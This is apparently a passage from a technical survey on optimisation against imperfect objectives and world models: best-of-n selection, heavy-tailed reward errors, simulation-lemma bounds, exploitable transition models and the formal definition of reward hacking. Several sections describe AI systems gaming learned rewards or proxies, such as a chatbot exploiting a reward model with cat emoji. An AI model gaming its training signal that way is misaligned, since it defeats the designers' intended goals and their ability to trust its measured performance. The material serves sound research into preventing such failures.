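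In practice, some learned ratings fail under much less optimisation than others. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models, which are trained to score a language model's answers, on five sets of tasks with up to 32 answers per question. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top-rated eighth of the answers was no worse than average. All six exceptions came from the same set of programming tasks. With one of these six reward models, accuracy was highest for the best of 2 answers and was 6 percentage points lower for the best of 32. With three others, accuracy fell with every added candidate, by 8 to 17 points in total. A wrong program is usually harmless, but these cases show that choosing the top-rated of just two candidates can already give a worse result than taking a single answer.

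### What a very high rating is evidence of

Suppose a plan receives a rating of 20 when most ratings lie between −3 and 3. It may be a very good plan with a large error, or an ordinary plan with an enormous error. Which is more likely depends on how quickly the probability of an error falls with its size. If values and errors follow the same normal distribution, the most likely explanation is a value of 10 and an error of 10, because two large deviations are more likely than one twice as large. If enormous errors are much more common than in a normal distribution, an ordinary plan with an error of about 20 is far more likely.

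A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. An example is a distribution in which the probability of exceeding x is 1/x³. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a striking result about heavy-tailed errors. It concerns a common safeguard in the training of language models, which penalises the trained policy for departing from a default policy. The usual measure of the departure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

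D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log[ P(x)/Q(x) ],

where Q gives the probability of each outcome under the default and P its probability under the new policy. The divergence is zero if the two are identical. Choosing the best of n options gives a divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, a bound cited in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025). That comes to 0.19 for the best of 2 and 3.6 for the best of 100.

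The theorem states that if ratings under the default policy are heavy-tailed, then for any target, however high, and any divergence above zero, however small, some policy has an average rating above the target and stays within that divergence. The proof constructs one. It takes a high threshold t and raises the probability of a rating above t to c/t, for some constant c, while leaving behaviour otherwise unchanged. The average rating rises by about c or more, because the policy now gets a rating of at least t with probability c/t. The cost in divergence is roughly

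(c/t) × log[ (c/t) / (default probability of exceeding t) ].

As t grows, the first factor shrinks faster than the logarithm grows, so the cost goes to zero.

If the default policy's rating exceeds x with probability 1/x³ and c = 10, then at t = 1,000 the new policy gets a rating above 1,000 in 1% of cases, compared with one in a billion by default, and the divergence is about 0.15. At t = 1,000,000, it gets a rating above a million in 0.001% of cases, and the divergence is about 0.0003. The average rating rises by at least 10 at both thresholds, yet the divergence is smaller than that from choosing the better of two random plans. With an exponential distribution, where the probability of exceeding x is e⁻ˣ, the same construction gives a divergence of about 10 at either threshold.

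Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the true value is light-tailed, a policy whose divergence shrinks to zero gains nothing in true value. Together, the theorems show that the rating can rise without limit while real performance stays the same. Kwa and colleagues extend the result to policies in settings such as text generation, where each action has only one possible outcome and the score depends only on the final state. A robot in an uncertain environment does not quite fit these conditions.

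The result shows that such a policy exists, but not that a weak search would find it. In the second example, the default policy gets a rating above a million once in 10¹⁸ attempts, so a planner that samples from the default would almost never find one. An optimiser can be weak because it compares few options or because it stays close to a default, and the theorem shows a danger only from the second kind. A training procedure that has found an extreme plan by other means can use it rarely enough to stay close to the default.

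Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true values, and true values have no upper limit, then loosening the penalty raises the true value without limit. They tested two openly available reward models for heavy tails and found that the scores were mostly close to a normal distribution. They also searched for texts with very high scores, but found none that would raise the average score much for little divergence. Using the best one in 1% of cases would have raised the average by only 0.026, at a divergence of about 13.

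This reassurance can fail when errors are not independent of true values. Suppose that true values are normally distributed with variance 1, and that errors have a variance of 4 for plans with values between −1 and 1 but are zero for all other plans. These errors are light-tailed and average zero at every value, but a plan with an extremely high rating is almost certainly mediocre. Kwa and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter reward model called Starling, among others, was light-tailed, and a Starling model of that size is among those that failed on programming tasks in tests by Gui and colleagues.

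### Useless and harmful optimisation

If the rating keeps rising while the true value stays the same, optimisation is useless but does not lead to a hazard, which would require the true value to fall. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) draws on earlier mathematical work to distinguish four regimes by what happens as an optimiser becomes more selective.

| Regime | What happens among the top-rated options |
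|---|---|
| Benign | Further optimisation continues to raise the true value |
| Weak | The correlation between rating and true value falls towards zero, and further optimisation is useless |
| Strong | The correlation becomes negative, and further optimisation lowers the true value |
| Catastrophic | The strong regime continues without limit, and the expected true value falls towards minus infinity |

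The analysis concerns the objectives used to train AI systems, but the mathematics applies to any rating that equals a true value plus an error, including one computed with a faulty world model. How reliable a very high rating is depends mainly on whether large errors are more common than large differences in true value. When true values have a heavier tail than errors, a very high rating usually means a very good option.

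"Harmful" can mean worse than moderate optimisation or worse than no optimisation. In one example from El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and errors are heavy-tailed. As selection gets stricter, the true value of the selected options rises, then drops sharply and returns to the average for a random option. Too much optimisation is therefore worse than a moderate amount, but no worse than none. The same holds for the heavy-tailed cases in Kwa and colleagues, who use "catastrophic" to mean a complete loss of the benefit.

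Selected options can be far worse on average than randomly chosen ones only if the errors depend on the true value. Gui and colleagues show that if errors are normally distributed but vary most for the worst options, a large enough search selects the worst options. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives an example in which large errors occur mainly when the true value is low, and the true value of the selected options falls to its minimum. It falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail, so light tails are not always safer. El-Mhamdi and Hoang similarly construct the catastrophic regime by giving worse options heavier-tailed errors. This dependence is a concern for world models, whose predictions are often worst near hazards because recorded data are scarce there.

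El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a case where one wrong number in a model of the environment had a large effect. A recommendation algorithm chose content for a simulated user over 100 rounds. The model had the user's tastes right but underestimated how strongly past content would change what the user asked for. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, predicted and true scores had a correlation of 0.8. The highest true score was 56,539, but the version with the highest predicted score had a true score of only 986. The researchers caution that such a simple simulation is not compelling evidence about real systems.

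They also offer a rule of thumb for how selective an optimiser can safely be when errors are heavy-tailed. If the correlation between rating and true value is ρ, selecting a fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.9 that fraction is about one half, which is about as selective as taking the better of two options. At 0.99 it is 14%, and selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is very rough, and it is far too strict in some of their own examples. When true values were also heavy-tailed, though less so than errors, the harmful effect appeared only once selection reached about one option in four million.

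Maier and colleagues conclude that the strong regime is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. Because nobody can calculate in advance where it begins, they argue for limiting how strongly developers optimise such systems. But this uncertainty does not show that the strong regime is the likely one. The theorems cover particular families of distributions, and an unknown error distribution could fall into any of the regimes.

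When people can check outcomes, they can use the results to limit optimisation instead of guessing at a limit. Gui and colleagues used half of their data to measure how good the top-rated answers really were and to choose a limit on the number of candidates, then tested that limit on the other half. Their statistic distinguished well between cases where a limit helped and cases where it did not. But they also prove that such a test guarantees nothing about searches larger than the one tested. A test with 32 candidates cannot rule out a hazard that affects one plan in a million, and with physical hazards each check may require a crash.

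### Which hazards a weak search can reach

Weak optimisation is probably usually safe. Demski and Garrabrant describe a second form of Goodhart's law, *extremal* Goodhart, in which optimisation pushes a system out of the range where the measure tracks the goal. For example, a car's model may predict braking well at every speed in its training data but badly at twice the highest speed. A planner that compares a few ordinary plans stays within the familiar range, so it rates them accurately. A more powerful planner that finds plans with higher speeds can fail suddenly. Demski and Garrabrant expect the extremal form to appear only at higher levels of optimisation than the regressional form.

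Weak optimisation can make an agent safer than no optimisation. Suppose that 1% of all plans are hazardous, and that the model correctly rates nine in ten of these below every safe plan but wrongly rates the rest, 0.1% of all plans, above every other plan. A plan chosen at random has a 1% chance of being hazardous. If the planner instead picks the higher-rated of two random plans, the chance falls to about 0.2%, because it almost always avoids the hazards that the model rates correctly. With 10 candidates the chance is back to about 1%, and with 100 it is 9.5%, so the safest number of candidates in this example is two. Quantilisers, which choose at random among the top-rated plans, are designed to strike a similar compromise between too little and too much optimisation.

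*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) makes a related case for language models, judging methods by how often the chosen answer beats a comparison answer. It shows that choosing the best of n answers is optimal by this standard if n is well tuned, although the method remains open to reward hacking. However, a win rate doesn't measure how bad the losses are, so a planner that wins 999 of 1,000 comparisons and causes a fatal accident in the other one still has a win rate of 99.9%.

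Sudden failure also weakens the case for relying on tests. In the example with 1% hazardous plans, an engineer who tried searches of two and three candidates would find both much safer than acting at random, and might reasonably conclude that more search would be safer still.

Whether a weak search reaches a hazard depends mainly on how often its candidates include hazardous plans that the model rates too highly. Each extra step can make such plans rarer. Suppose that a planner generates candidate plans by picking each action at random from ten options, and that only one sequence of actions leads to a hazard. If the sequence has three actions, one plan in 1,000 follows it, and a planner that picks the best of 100 candidates has at most a 9.5% chance of choosing it. With six actions, the chance is at most 0.01%. With 20, even a planner that compares a billion candidates has a chance of at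 most about one in 100 billion.

A planner can often reach a hazard that is many steps away if ordinary behaviour leads to it. On the icy road, the car cruises for a few seconds, which may take 30 identical actions, before it passes the last point at which it could stop. A planner that chose between cruising and braking by coin toss at each step would produce this sequence about once in a billion plans. If the planner instead cruises by default, with a probability of 95% at each step, the sequence appears in 21% of plans without any optimisation.

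Long sequences also offer less protection if the search can build them up gradually. If every correct action in the 20-step sequence raises the rating a little, a planner can try the ten options for the first step, keep the best, and move to the next. It then needs 200 comparisons instead of 10²⁰. Evolved controllers accumulate small improvements similarly. Weak search is therefore most likely to reach hazards that are a few steps away or lie along the agent's usual course. It is very unlikely to reach one that takes a long series of unusual, coordinated actions, unless the individual steps raise the rating.

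## How accurate must a model be before its plans can be trusted?

If a model predicts every plan's value accurately enough, a planner will choose well however extensively it searches. Several theorems specify how small the errors must be. They require small errors for every policy the agent might choose, whereas training makes errors small only on average.

### A guarantee for every policy

Let J(π) be the true value of a policy π and Ĵ(π) the value that the model predicts for it. Suppose that the two differ by at most ε for every policy under consideration. If a is the policy with the highest predicted value and b is the one with the highest true value, then

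J(b) ≤ Ĵ(b) + ε ≤ Ĵ(a) + ε ≤ J(a) + 2ε.

The first and last steps follow from the model's accuracy, and the middle step holds because no policy has a higher predicted value than a. The agent therefore loses at most 2ε by choosing a. Lobel and Parr (2024) also derive this result in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. Suppose that a policy's value is its probability of avoiding a collision and that no prediction is off by more than 0.01. The chosen policy's collision risk is then at most two percentage points above the lowest risk available, however many policies the planner compares.

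The loss reaches 2ε only if the model underrates the best policy by ε and overrates the chosen one by ε, but the two errors are often more alike. A model that underestimates every policy by 10 points has ε = 10, so the bound allows a loss of 20, but the model still ranks the policies perfectly and the agent loses nothing. Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, measured how far such errors cancel. They trained 45 policies for each of two simulated bodies, a running cheetah and a walking figure, and used a learned model to compare every pair. When two policies came from the same training run, the error in the predicted difference between them was about a tenth of the sum of their separate errors for the walker and about two thirds for the cheetah. The model put roughly 10% of all pairs in the wrong order for the walker and 2% for the cheetah.

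Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, compare accuracy for every policy with a stricter standard and a looser one. The stricter standard, matching the probability of every possible sequence of events, is infeasible in large environments. The looser one requires a model to match only the best achievable value, which is too weak to be useful because a model can match that value and still lead to the wrong policy.

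### Why low average error is not enough

Suppose a car's model is trained on a driving record in which one step in 10,000 was on ice. The model is completely wrong about ice and perfect about everything else, so the probability it assigns to wrong outcomes averages only 0.0001 over the training data. The planner then chooses an icy back road because it looks quicker, and the car spends half its steps there. The average error along this route is 0.5, which is 5,000 times the error on the training data.

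Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, put this ratio into a bound. For each policy, let c be the largest factor by which the policy visits any state and action more often than the training data did. If a is the best policy according to the model, then compared with any other policy b it loses at most

½(c_a + c_b) × γR/(1 − γ)² × (average training error),

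where R is the range of the cost per step, and the error in each state is the sum of the absolute differences between true and predicted probabilities. Designers can keep c_b small by recording data from someone who already does the task well. They have much less control over c_a, because a doesn't exist until the model has been trained, and c_a has no upper limit if a goes where the data never went. Ross and Bagnell expect a to go there for much the same reason that planners favour unfamiliar plans: where data are scarce, the model may greatly underestimate costs.

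Learned reward functions have a similar problem, which *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* calls error-regret mismatch. The learned function has a low average error on its training data, but the policy that maximises it performs badly under the true reward. The paper sets limits on the average error and on the policy's loss, and counts a data source as safe if every reward function within the error limit leads to a policy within the loss limit.

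Any source of training data that covers every state and action is safe if the limit on average error is low enough. But the less often the rarest combination of state and action appears, the lower the limit must be, because even a large error about something so rare barely changes the average. For any fixed limits, data are unsafe if some bad policy sticks to behaviour that the data rarely include. The post's example is a chatbot that gives harmful answers with a cat emoji in place of every space. Almost no training data would look like that, so mistakenly assigning such answers a high reward would barely affect the training score.

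In some environments, no source of data is safe. If 1,000 bad policies behave in ways that don't overlap, at least one of them must account for 0.1% of the data or less. The same reasoning applies to world models, where a false prediction about a rare action can raise its apparent value just as a false reward can.

These are worst-case results. A source of data counts as unsafe if a single bad reward function fits it, even if no real training procedure would produce that function. Lukas notes that deep learning often does better than the worst case and describes the results as weak evidence that current alignment techniques are too immature for high-stakes use.

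Ross and Bagnell's remedy is to collect some of the data with the agent's own policies. In each round, half the new data come from a fixed exploration scheme and half from running the current best policy, and the designers then refit the model to everything collected so far. This removes c_a from the bound. On a simulated helicopter learning to hover, the method eventually worked with all three exploration schemes tested, whereas fitting a model to exploration data alone worked with only one. But the method corrects the model's mistakes by having the agent act on them, which is harmless in a simulator but could destroy a real helicopter.

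### From one-step errors to the value of a policy

A designer who wants the 2ε guarantee needs to know how errors in single predictions affect the value of a whole policy. The standard result is the *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved as a step towards showing that an agent can learn to act well in a reasonable number of trials. If every transition probability and every average reward in the model is within α of the truth, then the value of every policy is within ε of the truth, provided that α is at most of the order of

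(ε/(N·T·G))²,

where N is the number of states, T is the planning horizon in steps and G is the largest possible total reward over that horizon.

The proof splits the possible histories into two groups. Histories that include a very improbable transition are together so unlikely that they hardly affect the average. In the other group, each transition probability in the model is within a small percentage of the true one, so the probability of a whole history is off by at most that percentage compounded over T steps.

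This requires extreme accuracy. With 1,000 states, a horizon of 100 steps, a maximum total reward of 100 and ε = 1, α is around 10⁻¹⁴, and the formula gives around 10²⁸ visits per state to reach that accuracy. The size of this number didn't matter for Kearns and Singh's purpose, which was to prove that it grows polynomially rather than exponentially.

Later versions of the lemma require much less accuracy. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, over all states and actions. (In the previous section, δ was the share of hazardous plans.) For each state and action, this share is the *total variation distance*, half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and predicted probabilities. Let h = 1/(1 − γ) be the effective horizon, and suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the agent knows them exactly. Then, in the usual modern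 form of the lemma, no policy's predicted value is off by more than δh(h − 1).

Lobel and Parr found that this overstates the error, because it lets the model misplace a further δ of the total probability at every step without end. With δ = 0.01, the model would have misplaced 200% of the probability after 200 steps. Their proof instead tracks how much the true and predicted distributions still have in common. Each step preserves at least a share 1 − δ of the overlap, so after t steps at least (1 − δ)ᵗ remains, and at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ of the reward at that step can be wrong. After 200 steps that is 87%. Adding up the discounted errors gives

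B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ).

With h = 100 and δ = 0.02, the old bound is 198 and the new one is 66. The old bound is useless because no policy can be worth more than 100.

No smaller bound can hold for every environment. In an example adapted from Lobel and Parr, a robot earns one point per step until it breaks down, and nothing afterwards. It has a 1% chance of breaking down at each step, but its model predicts that it never will. At h = 100, this 1% error per step leads the model to predict a value of 100 when the true value is about 50, so the error in value is exactly B.

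### When an imperfect model must reverse a ranking

An optimiser only needs the policies in the right order, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, from May 2026, studies when a learned model gets the order wrong. By its definition, the true and learned transition models are *exploitable*, for a given reward function and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

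One such pair is enough, whether or not any agent would ever choose between those two policies.

Suppose a robot can leave a room by three doors. The first leads to a lift and is worth 10, the second to a ramp and is worth 8, and the third to an open stairwell and is worth 0. The robot's model wrongly predicts that the second door also leads to the stairwell, so it rates the doors 10, 0 and 0. If the robot has to commit to one door, the model has created a false tie between the second and third doors, but it hasn't reversed the ranking of any pair.

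Suppose the robot can choose at random, with any probabilities. Tossing a coin between the lift and the stairwell is worth 5, and the model predicts this correctly. Always taking the ramp is worth 8, but the model predicts 0. The model therefore ranks the coin toss, which carries a 50% chance of falling down the stairs, above the ramp.

Small changes of policy can reveal the same fault. Suppose that the robot takes the lift 80% of the time, the ramp 10% and the stairwell 10%. The true value of this policy is 8.8, and the model predicts 8. If the robot changes these probabilities to 81%, 8% and 11%, the predicted value rises to 8.1 while the true value falls to 8.74. A value function has a *gradient* at each policy, the direction in which changing the probabilities raises the value fastest. If the true gradient and the model's gradient point in different directions, some small step raises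 the predicted value but lowers the true value.

The paper's main theorem builds on this. It applies to environments with finitely many states and actions, and to any set of policies that contains an *open subset*. That is, the set includes some policy that gives every action a positive probability, along with every policy obtained by changing those probabilities slightly. On such a set, two transition models are exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

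If the gradients differ in direction anywhere in the open subset, a small step produces a reversal. Suppose instead that they agree throughout it. A policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, and the values of such a function on a small open region determine it everywhere. The agreement therefore extends to the whole space of policies, and the two models must rank every policy in the same order.

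The theorem is weaker than the paper's title might suggest. It applies only to models that already make at least one mistake in ranking policies, and it shows that these mistakes can't all be false ties, although they all were when the robot had to commit to one door.

Restricting an agent to good policies doesn't remove the reversals. The paper shows that the theorem also holds for the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the best, and for policies that are almost deterministic, such as those that give one action at least 99% probability in every state. Restricting the agent to good policies does limit the loss, because if every policy in the set is truly within 0.1 of the best, choosing the wrong one loses at most 0.1.

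The question is unresolved for a finite set of policies, such as a planner's list of 100 candidates. The robot with three doors shows that a wrong model can rank a finite set imperfectly without causing any reversals. Mild conditions guarantee that some imperfect reward function has this property, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that similar conditions don't guarantee the same for transition models.

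The paper's counterexample has two states and three policies. The first policy earns a reward in both states, the second in neither and the third in only one. Every possible transition model ranks these policies in the same order, so none can rank them wrongly. The example therefore rules out a guarantee that every finite set of policies allows a harmless ranking error. It isn't evidence that exploitation is inevitable, because no model in the example can be exploited. The paper leaves open which tasks and finite sets of policies do allow a harmless error.

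### The safe horizon

Many reversals are too small to matter, so the paper also defines a version with a threshold. Two models are *ε-exploitable* if, for some pair of policies, the true model prefers one by more than ε and the learned model prefers the other by more than ε. Its second theorem rules this out, on every set of policies, whenever the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]/2.

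H is the *safe horizon*, in steps. The tolerance ε is the largest reversal the designer will accept, in units of reward, where each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. As before, δ is the largest share of probability that the model misplaces for any state and action.

The proof uses Lobel and Parr's bound, under which no model error exceeds B. If both preferences exceed ε, the model's errors on the two policies add up to more than 2ε, so at least one error exceeds ε. This can't happen while B ≤ ε. Solving B = ε for the horizon gives H.

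With ε = 1, the formula simplifies to H = 1 + 1/√δ. The safe horizon is 11 steps for δ = 0.01 and 101 steps for δ = 0.0001, so cutting the error a hundredfold lengthens the horizon only about ninefold. To plan ten seconds ahead, a car that chooses ten actions a second would need a model that misplaces no more than about one part in 10,000 of the probability in every situation.

The horizon grows this slowly with accuracy partly because ε is held fixed. A loss of one point is 9% of the largest possible value at a horizon of 11 steps and 1% at 101 steps. If the designer instead accepts reversals of up to a tenth of the largest possible value, the same bound gives a horizon of 1 + 1/(9δ), which grows almost in proportion to accuracy.

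| Largest misplaced share, δ | Safe horizon for a tolerance of 1 point | Safe horizon for a tolerance of 10% of the largest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 steps | 2 steps |
| 0.01 | 11 steps | 12 steps |
| 0.001 | 33 steps | 112 steps |
| 0.0001 | 101 steps | 1,112 steps |

The fixed tolerance is more relevant to a harm like a dented bumper, which costs the same to repair however long the drive is.

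Staying within the safe horizon doesn't limit the agent's loss to ε, because the definition excludes near-ties. Suppose one robot policy never causes a breakdown and another has a 2% chance of causing one at every step, while the model predicts 1% for both. Then δ = 0.01, and at a horizon of 11 steps the model assigns both policies a value of 10. Their true values are 11 and about 9.2. An agent that breaks the tie the wrong way loses about 1.8 points, although the models are not 1-exploitable. The 2ε bound still caps the loss at 2.

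In other cases the theorem's bound is far higher than it needs to be. The paper compares four pairs of transition models in an environment with three states, over a horizon of ten steps, using policies that choose the first action with the same probability in every state. The bound on reversals for these pairs is between 5.6 and 8.8 points. Two pairs had no reversals, including one in which the second model misplaced up to 14% of the probability, and the largest reversals in the other two were 0.66 and 4.35 points. The bound is tight because some environment reaches it, but in most environments the largest reversal may be much smaller.

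### Reversed rankings and real hazards

The optimiser may never choose the wrongly ranked policy. The robot's model is badly wrong about the ramp, but its top-rated policy is to take the lift every time, which is in fact the best policy. A reversal does harm if it affects the policies that the search compares, and the theorem doesn't establish how often that happens.

Ariq and Ahmad looked for such harm by taking ten policies on each task and training them further inside a fixed model. True performance fell on both tasks, and the model ranked the old and new versions in the wrong order in 30% of cases for the cheetah and 20% for the walker. In one case, a policy's true return fell from 328.8 to 150.0 while its predicted return rose from 371.6 to 372.9. On average, though, predicted returns also fell, so the optimiser was not systematically finding policies that the model overrated. More often,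 the predicted return fell by less than the true return.

A reversal can occur between two safe policies, for example when the model is wrong only about which gives passengers the smoother ride. A model can also miss a hazard without a reversal. If it understates the risk of every route equally, a planner that checks routes against a fixed limit may accept a hazardous one.

Severe harms weaken the guarantee further. The formula assumes rewards between 0 and 1, and for any other range the tolerance scales with its width. Suppose a crash loses 1,000 points and an ordinary step earns up to 1, so rewards span 1,001 points. With δ = 0.0001 and ε = 1, the theorem still guarantees a horizon of 101 steps, but it rules out only reversals of more than 1,001 points, which is more than a crash loses. Ruling out reversals of more than 10 points, the expected loss from a 1% chance of a crash, requires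 an ε of about 0.01, which reduces the safe horizon to between 10 and 11 steps.

### Measuring the error

To use the safe horizon, a designer needs a value for δ, which is a maximum over every state and action, including ones that no sensible policy would reach. Designers can rarely measure this for a large learned model. Ross and Bagnell point out that the error can't be computed directly from recorded data, because the data contain outcomes and the error is a difference between probabilities. Checking indirectly takes many trials. To be 95% confident that an action has no unpredicted outcome with a probability of at least 1 in 10,000, an engineer would need to try it about 30,000 times in the same state without seeing one, but a model that works from camera images may never encounter exactly the same state twice.

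Total variation distance is also a harsh measure for physical systems. If a car stops exactly 20 metres from a lorry and its model predicts 20.001 metres with certainty, the two distributions don't overlap, so δ is 1, just as it would be if the model had predicted a crash. The safe horizon for ε = 1 is then two steps. Dann and colleagues suggest that models of continuous environments should use measures that account for how far apart the outcomes are. The earlier bound on accumulated error did this, but it required a limit on how fast small differences grow.

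Requiring a low maximum error over all states is also stricter than necessary. Ariq and Ahmad start from an exact formula in which the error in a policy's value depends only on one-step errors in the states the policy visits. Each error is weighted by how often the policy visits that state and by how much the error changes the predicted future reward. The accuracy of the predicted value therefore depends on the average error along the chosen policy's path. This average can be far below the maximum error and far above the average error on the training data. But the designer doesn't know the path in advance, and would have to predict it with the same model whose accuracy is in question. *Memphis* (2026), which describes a simulated task for testing AI agents, uses a bound of this kind, with each error weighted by how often the agent meets it. The paper doesn't estimate the one-step errors,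 so the bound gives no numerical guarantee on an agent's score.

Dann and colleagues propose training the model against an opponent that searches for the policy whose predicted and true values differ most. The designers collect new data in the states that policy visits, correct the model and repeat. In simulated control tasks, this cut prediction error in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. As with Ross and Bagnell's method, the new data have to come from the real environment.

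A less demanding option is to leave the model as it is and test only the leading candidate policies in reality. Ariq and Ahmad's procedure does this, and counts one policy as better than another only when the real results support it with high confidence. Its confidence intervals were reliable but so wide that they seldom showed which policy was better. With 64 real test runs, the most allowed, the procedure could certify its choice in 13% of cases for the cheetah and in none for the walker.

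## What happens when the objective is wrong as well?

The bounds in the previous section cover errors in the model but take the objective as given. Designers often give an agent a *proxy objective*, a measurable score that stands in for what they want. A wrong proxy can lead an agent into harm even when its model is perfect, and can make a modest model error more dangerous.

### One harm, two repairs

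A hospital robot can reach a ward by a long corridor or by a short one that passes an open stairwell. The short corridor saves 20 seconds, but the robot falls down the stairs on one trip in ten. The designers subtract one point for each second and 1,000 for a fall. By their standard, the short corridor saves 20 points in time but loses an expected 100 to falls, so the robot should take the long one.

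A robot with the right objective will still take the short corridor if its model puts the chance of a fall at zero. The same happens if the model is right but the objective counts only travel time. The robot falls equally often in both cases, but the first requires correcting the model and the second requires correcting the objective.

The robot with the wrong model needs better data or better sensors. Raising its penalty for falls from 1,000 points to a million would change nothing, because the penalty is multiplied by the model's estimate of the chance of falling, which is zero. The robot with the wrong objective needs a penalty for falls, and more accurate predictions would not help it. Engineers can find the fault in the first robot by comparing its predictions with what happened, since a fall contradicts them. The same comparison won't expose the fault in the second robot, because its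 model already predicted that it might fall.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising machine behaviour, similarly distinguishes agents that game their training signal from agents that break the intended constraints of their training environment. It describes these categories as somewhat overlapping, and the repairs can overlap too. A designer who knew about the stairwell could penalise entering the short corridor, which would keep both robots out of it. But the faulty model would still predict that the stairwell was safe to approach from any other direction.

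### How the two errors combine

Errors that are harmless on their own can combine to make the robot fall. In the table, the robot takes the short corridor whenever the expected penalty for falling is less than the 20 points that route saves.

| Penalty in the objective | Fall risk in the model | Expected penalty | Corridor chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (right) | 10% (right) | 100 | Long |
| 500 | 10% (right) | 50 | Long |
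| 1,000 (right) | 3% | 30 | Long |
| 500 | 3% | 15 | Short |
| 100 | 50% | 50 | Long |
| 100 | 10% (right) | 10 | Short |

Neither a halved penalty nor a modelled risk of 3% does harm on its own, but the two errors together make the robot take the short corridor.

The last two rows show errors that cancel. A robot with a penalty of only 100 stays out of the short corridor because its model greatly exaggerates the risk. If engineers correct the model but not the objective, the robot starts using the corridor. A more accurate model can therefore make an agent more dangerous when its objective has an unnoticed fault.

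The same interaction appears in the general formula. Write J(M, r) for the value of a policy under a transition model M and a reward function r, with hats for the agent's versions. The total error in the policy's predicted value is

J(M̂, r̂) − J(M, r) = [J(M̂, r̂) − J(M, r̂)] + [J(M, r̂) − J(M, r)].

The first bracket is the effect of the wrong model and the second is the effect of the wrong objective. They add up if they have the same sign and partly cancel otherwise. Dann and colleagues use this kind of split to extend their training method to rewards, so that the opponent looks for policies where either the dynamics or the rewards are poorly modelled.

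Many agents learn a reward model from data and apply it to the states that their world model predicts. Errors in the predicted states then become errors in the reward. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) works this out for one class of world models. Let e(t) be the accumulated error in the predicted state after t steps, L_R the most that the learned reward can change per unit of distance, and ε_R the reward model's error on a correct state. The reward at step t is then off by at most

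L_R·e(t) + ε_R.

If e(t) grows by a fixed amount per step, its total contribution over a plan grows with the square of the plan's length, while the contribution of ε_R grows only in proportion to the length. Suppose the state error grows by 1 centimetre per step, the reward changes by at most one point per metre, and the reward model is off by at most 0.05 points per step. Over 10 steps, the state error contributes at most 0.55 points and the reward model's error at most 0.5. Over 100 steps, these limits rise to 50.5 and 5. On long plans, even an accurate reward model can produce badly wrong totals because it is applied to wrongly predicted states.

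*On Training in Imagination* (2026) measured how quickly reward error and dynamics error shrink with more data, in an artificial control task whose dynamics and rewards came from small random neural networks. Ten times as much data cut the reward error by about 89% but the dynamics error by only about 22%. This suggests the world model may often be the harder part to learn, although one artificial task is weak evidence. The recorded rewards in the experiment were also correct by construction, whereas a hospital might record only journey times. More data would then help the robot predict journey times but would not add a penalty for falls.

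### When a proxy reverses a ranking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Let J(π) be a policy's value under the true reward and J̃(π) its value under the proxy, both in the same environment. The two reward functions are *hackable*, for a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

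J(π) > J(π′) but J̃(π′) > J̃(π).

The definition of exploitability in the previous section has the same form, but there the reward stayed fixed and the transition model varied, whereas here the agent may predict everything correctly.

In their example, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is truly worth one point. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, because no combination of rooms scores higher on the proxy while being truly worse. If the rooms differ in true value, whether a proxy that gives one point per room is hackable depends on how much they differ. When the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, this proxy never reverses a ranking. If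 the kitchen is worth 3 points instead, the proxy wrongly ranks cleaning the attic and the bedroom, worth 2.5 points together, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

Roughly, a designer can leave details out of the proxy as long as they matter less in total than any single detail that stays in. This holds only while the robot must either clean a room or not. Suppose it can also clean a room with some probability, and the proxy ignores the kitchen. Cleaning only the attic, 60% of the time, scores 0.6 on the proxy and is truly worth 0.6. Cleaning the attic 50% of the time and the kitchen every time scores 0.5 but is truly worth 1.5. The proxy was safe for fixed choices, but it now ranks the worse option higher.

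Skalse and colleagues prove that, on any set of policies that allows small changes of probability in every direction, a proxy reward either ranks all the policies in the same order as the true reward, rates them all equally, or is hackable. The exploitability theorem extends this result to transition models.

A hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. As with exploitability, one reversed pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if no optimiser is likely to find it. A robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover a way to stop climate change, but if a policy that did so existed and had a low proxy score and a high true value, the robot's proxy would be hackable. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may therefore be too strict. They advise treating a learned reward as a tool for training a policy in a controlled setting, and validating the policy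 before deployment.

### Rewriting model exploitation as reward hacking

The two definitions have the same form, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that every case of model exploitation can be rewritten as a case of reward hacking, but not the reverse.

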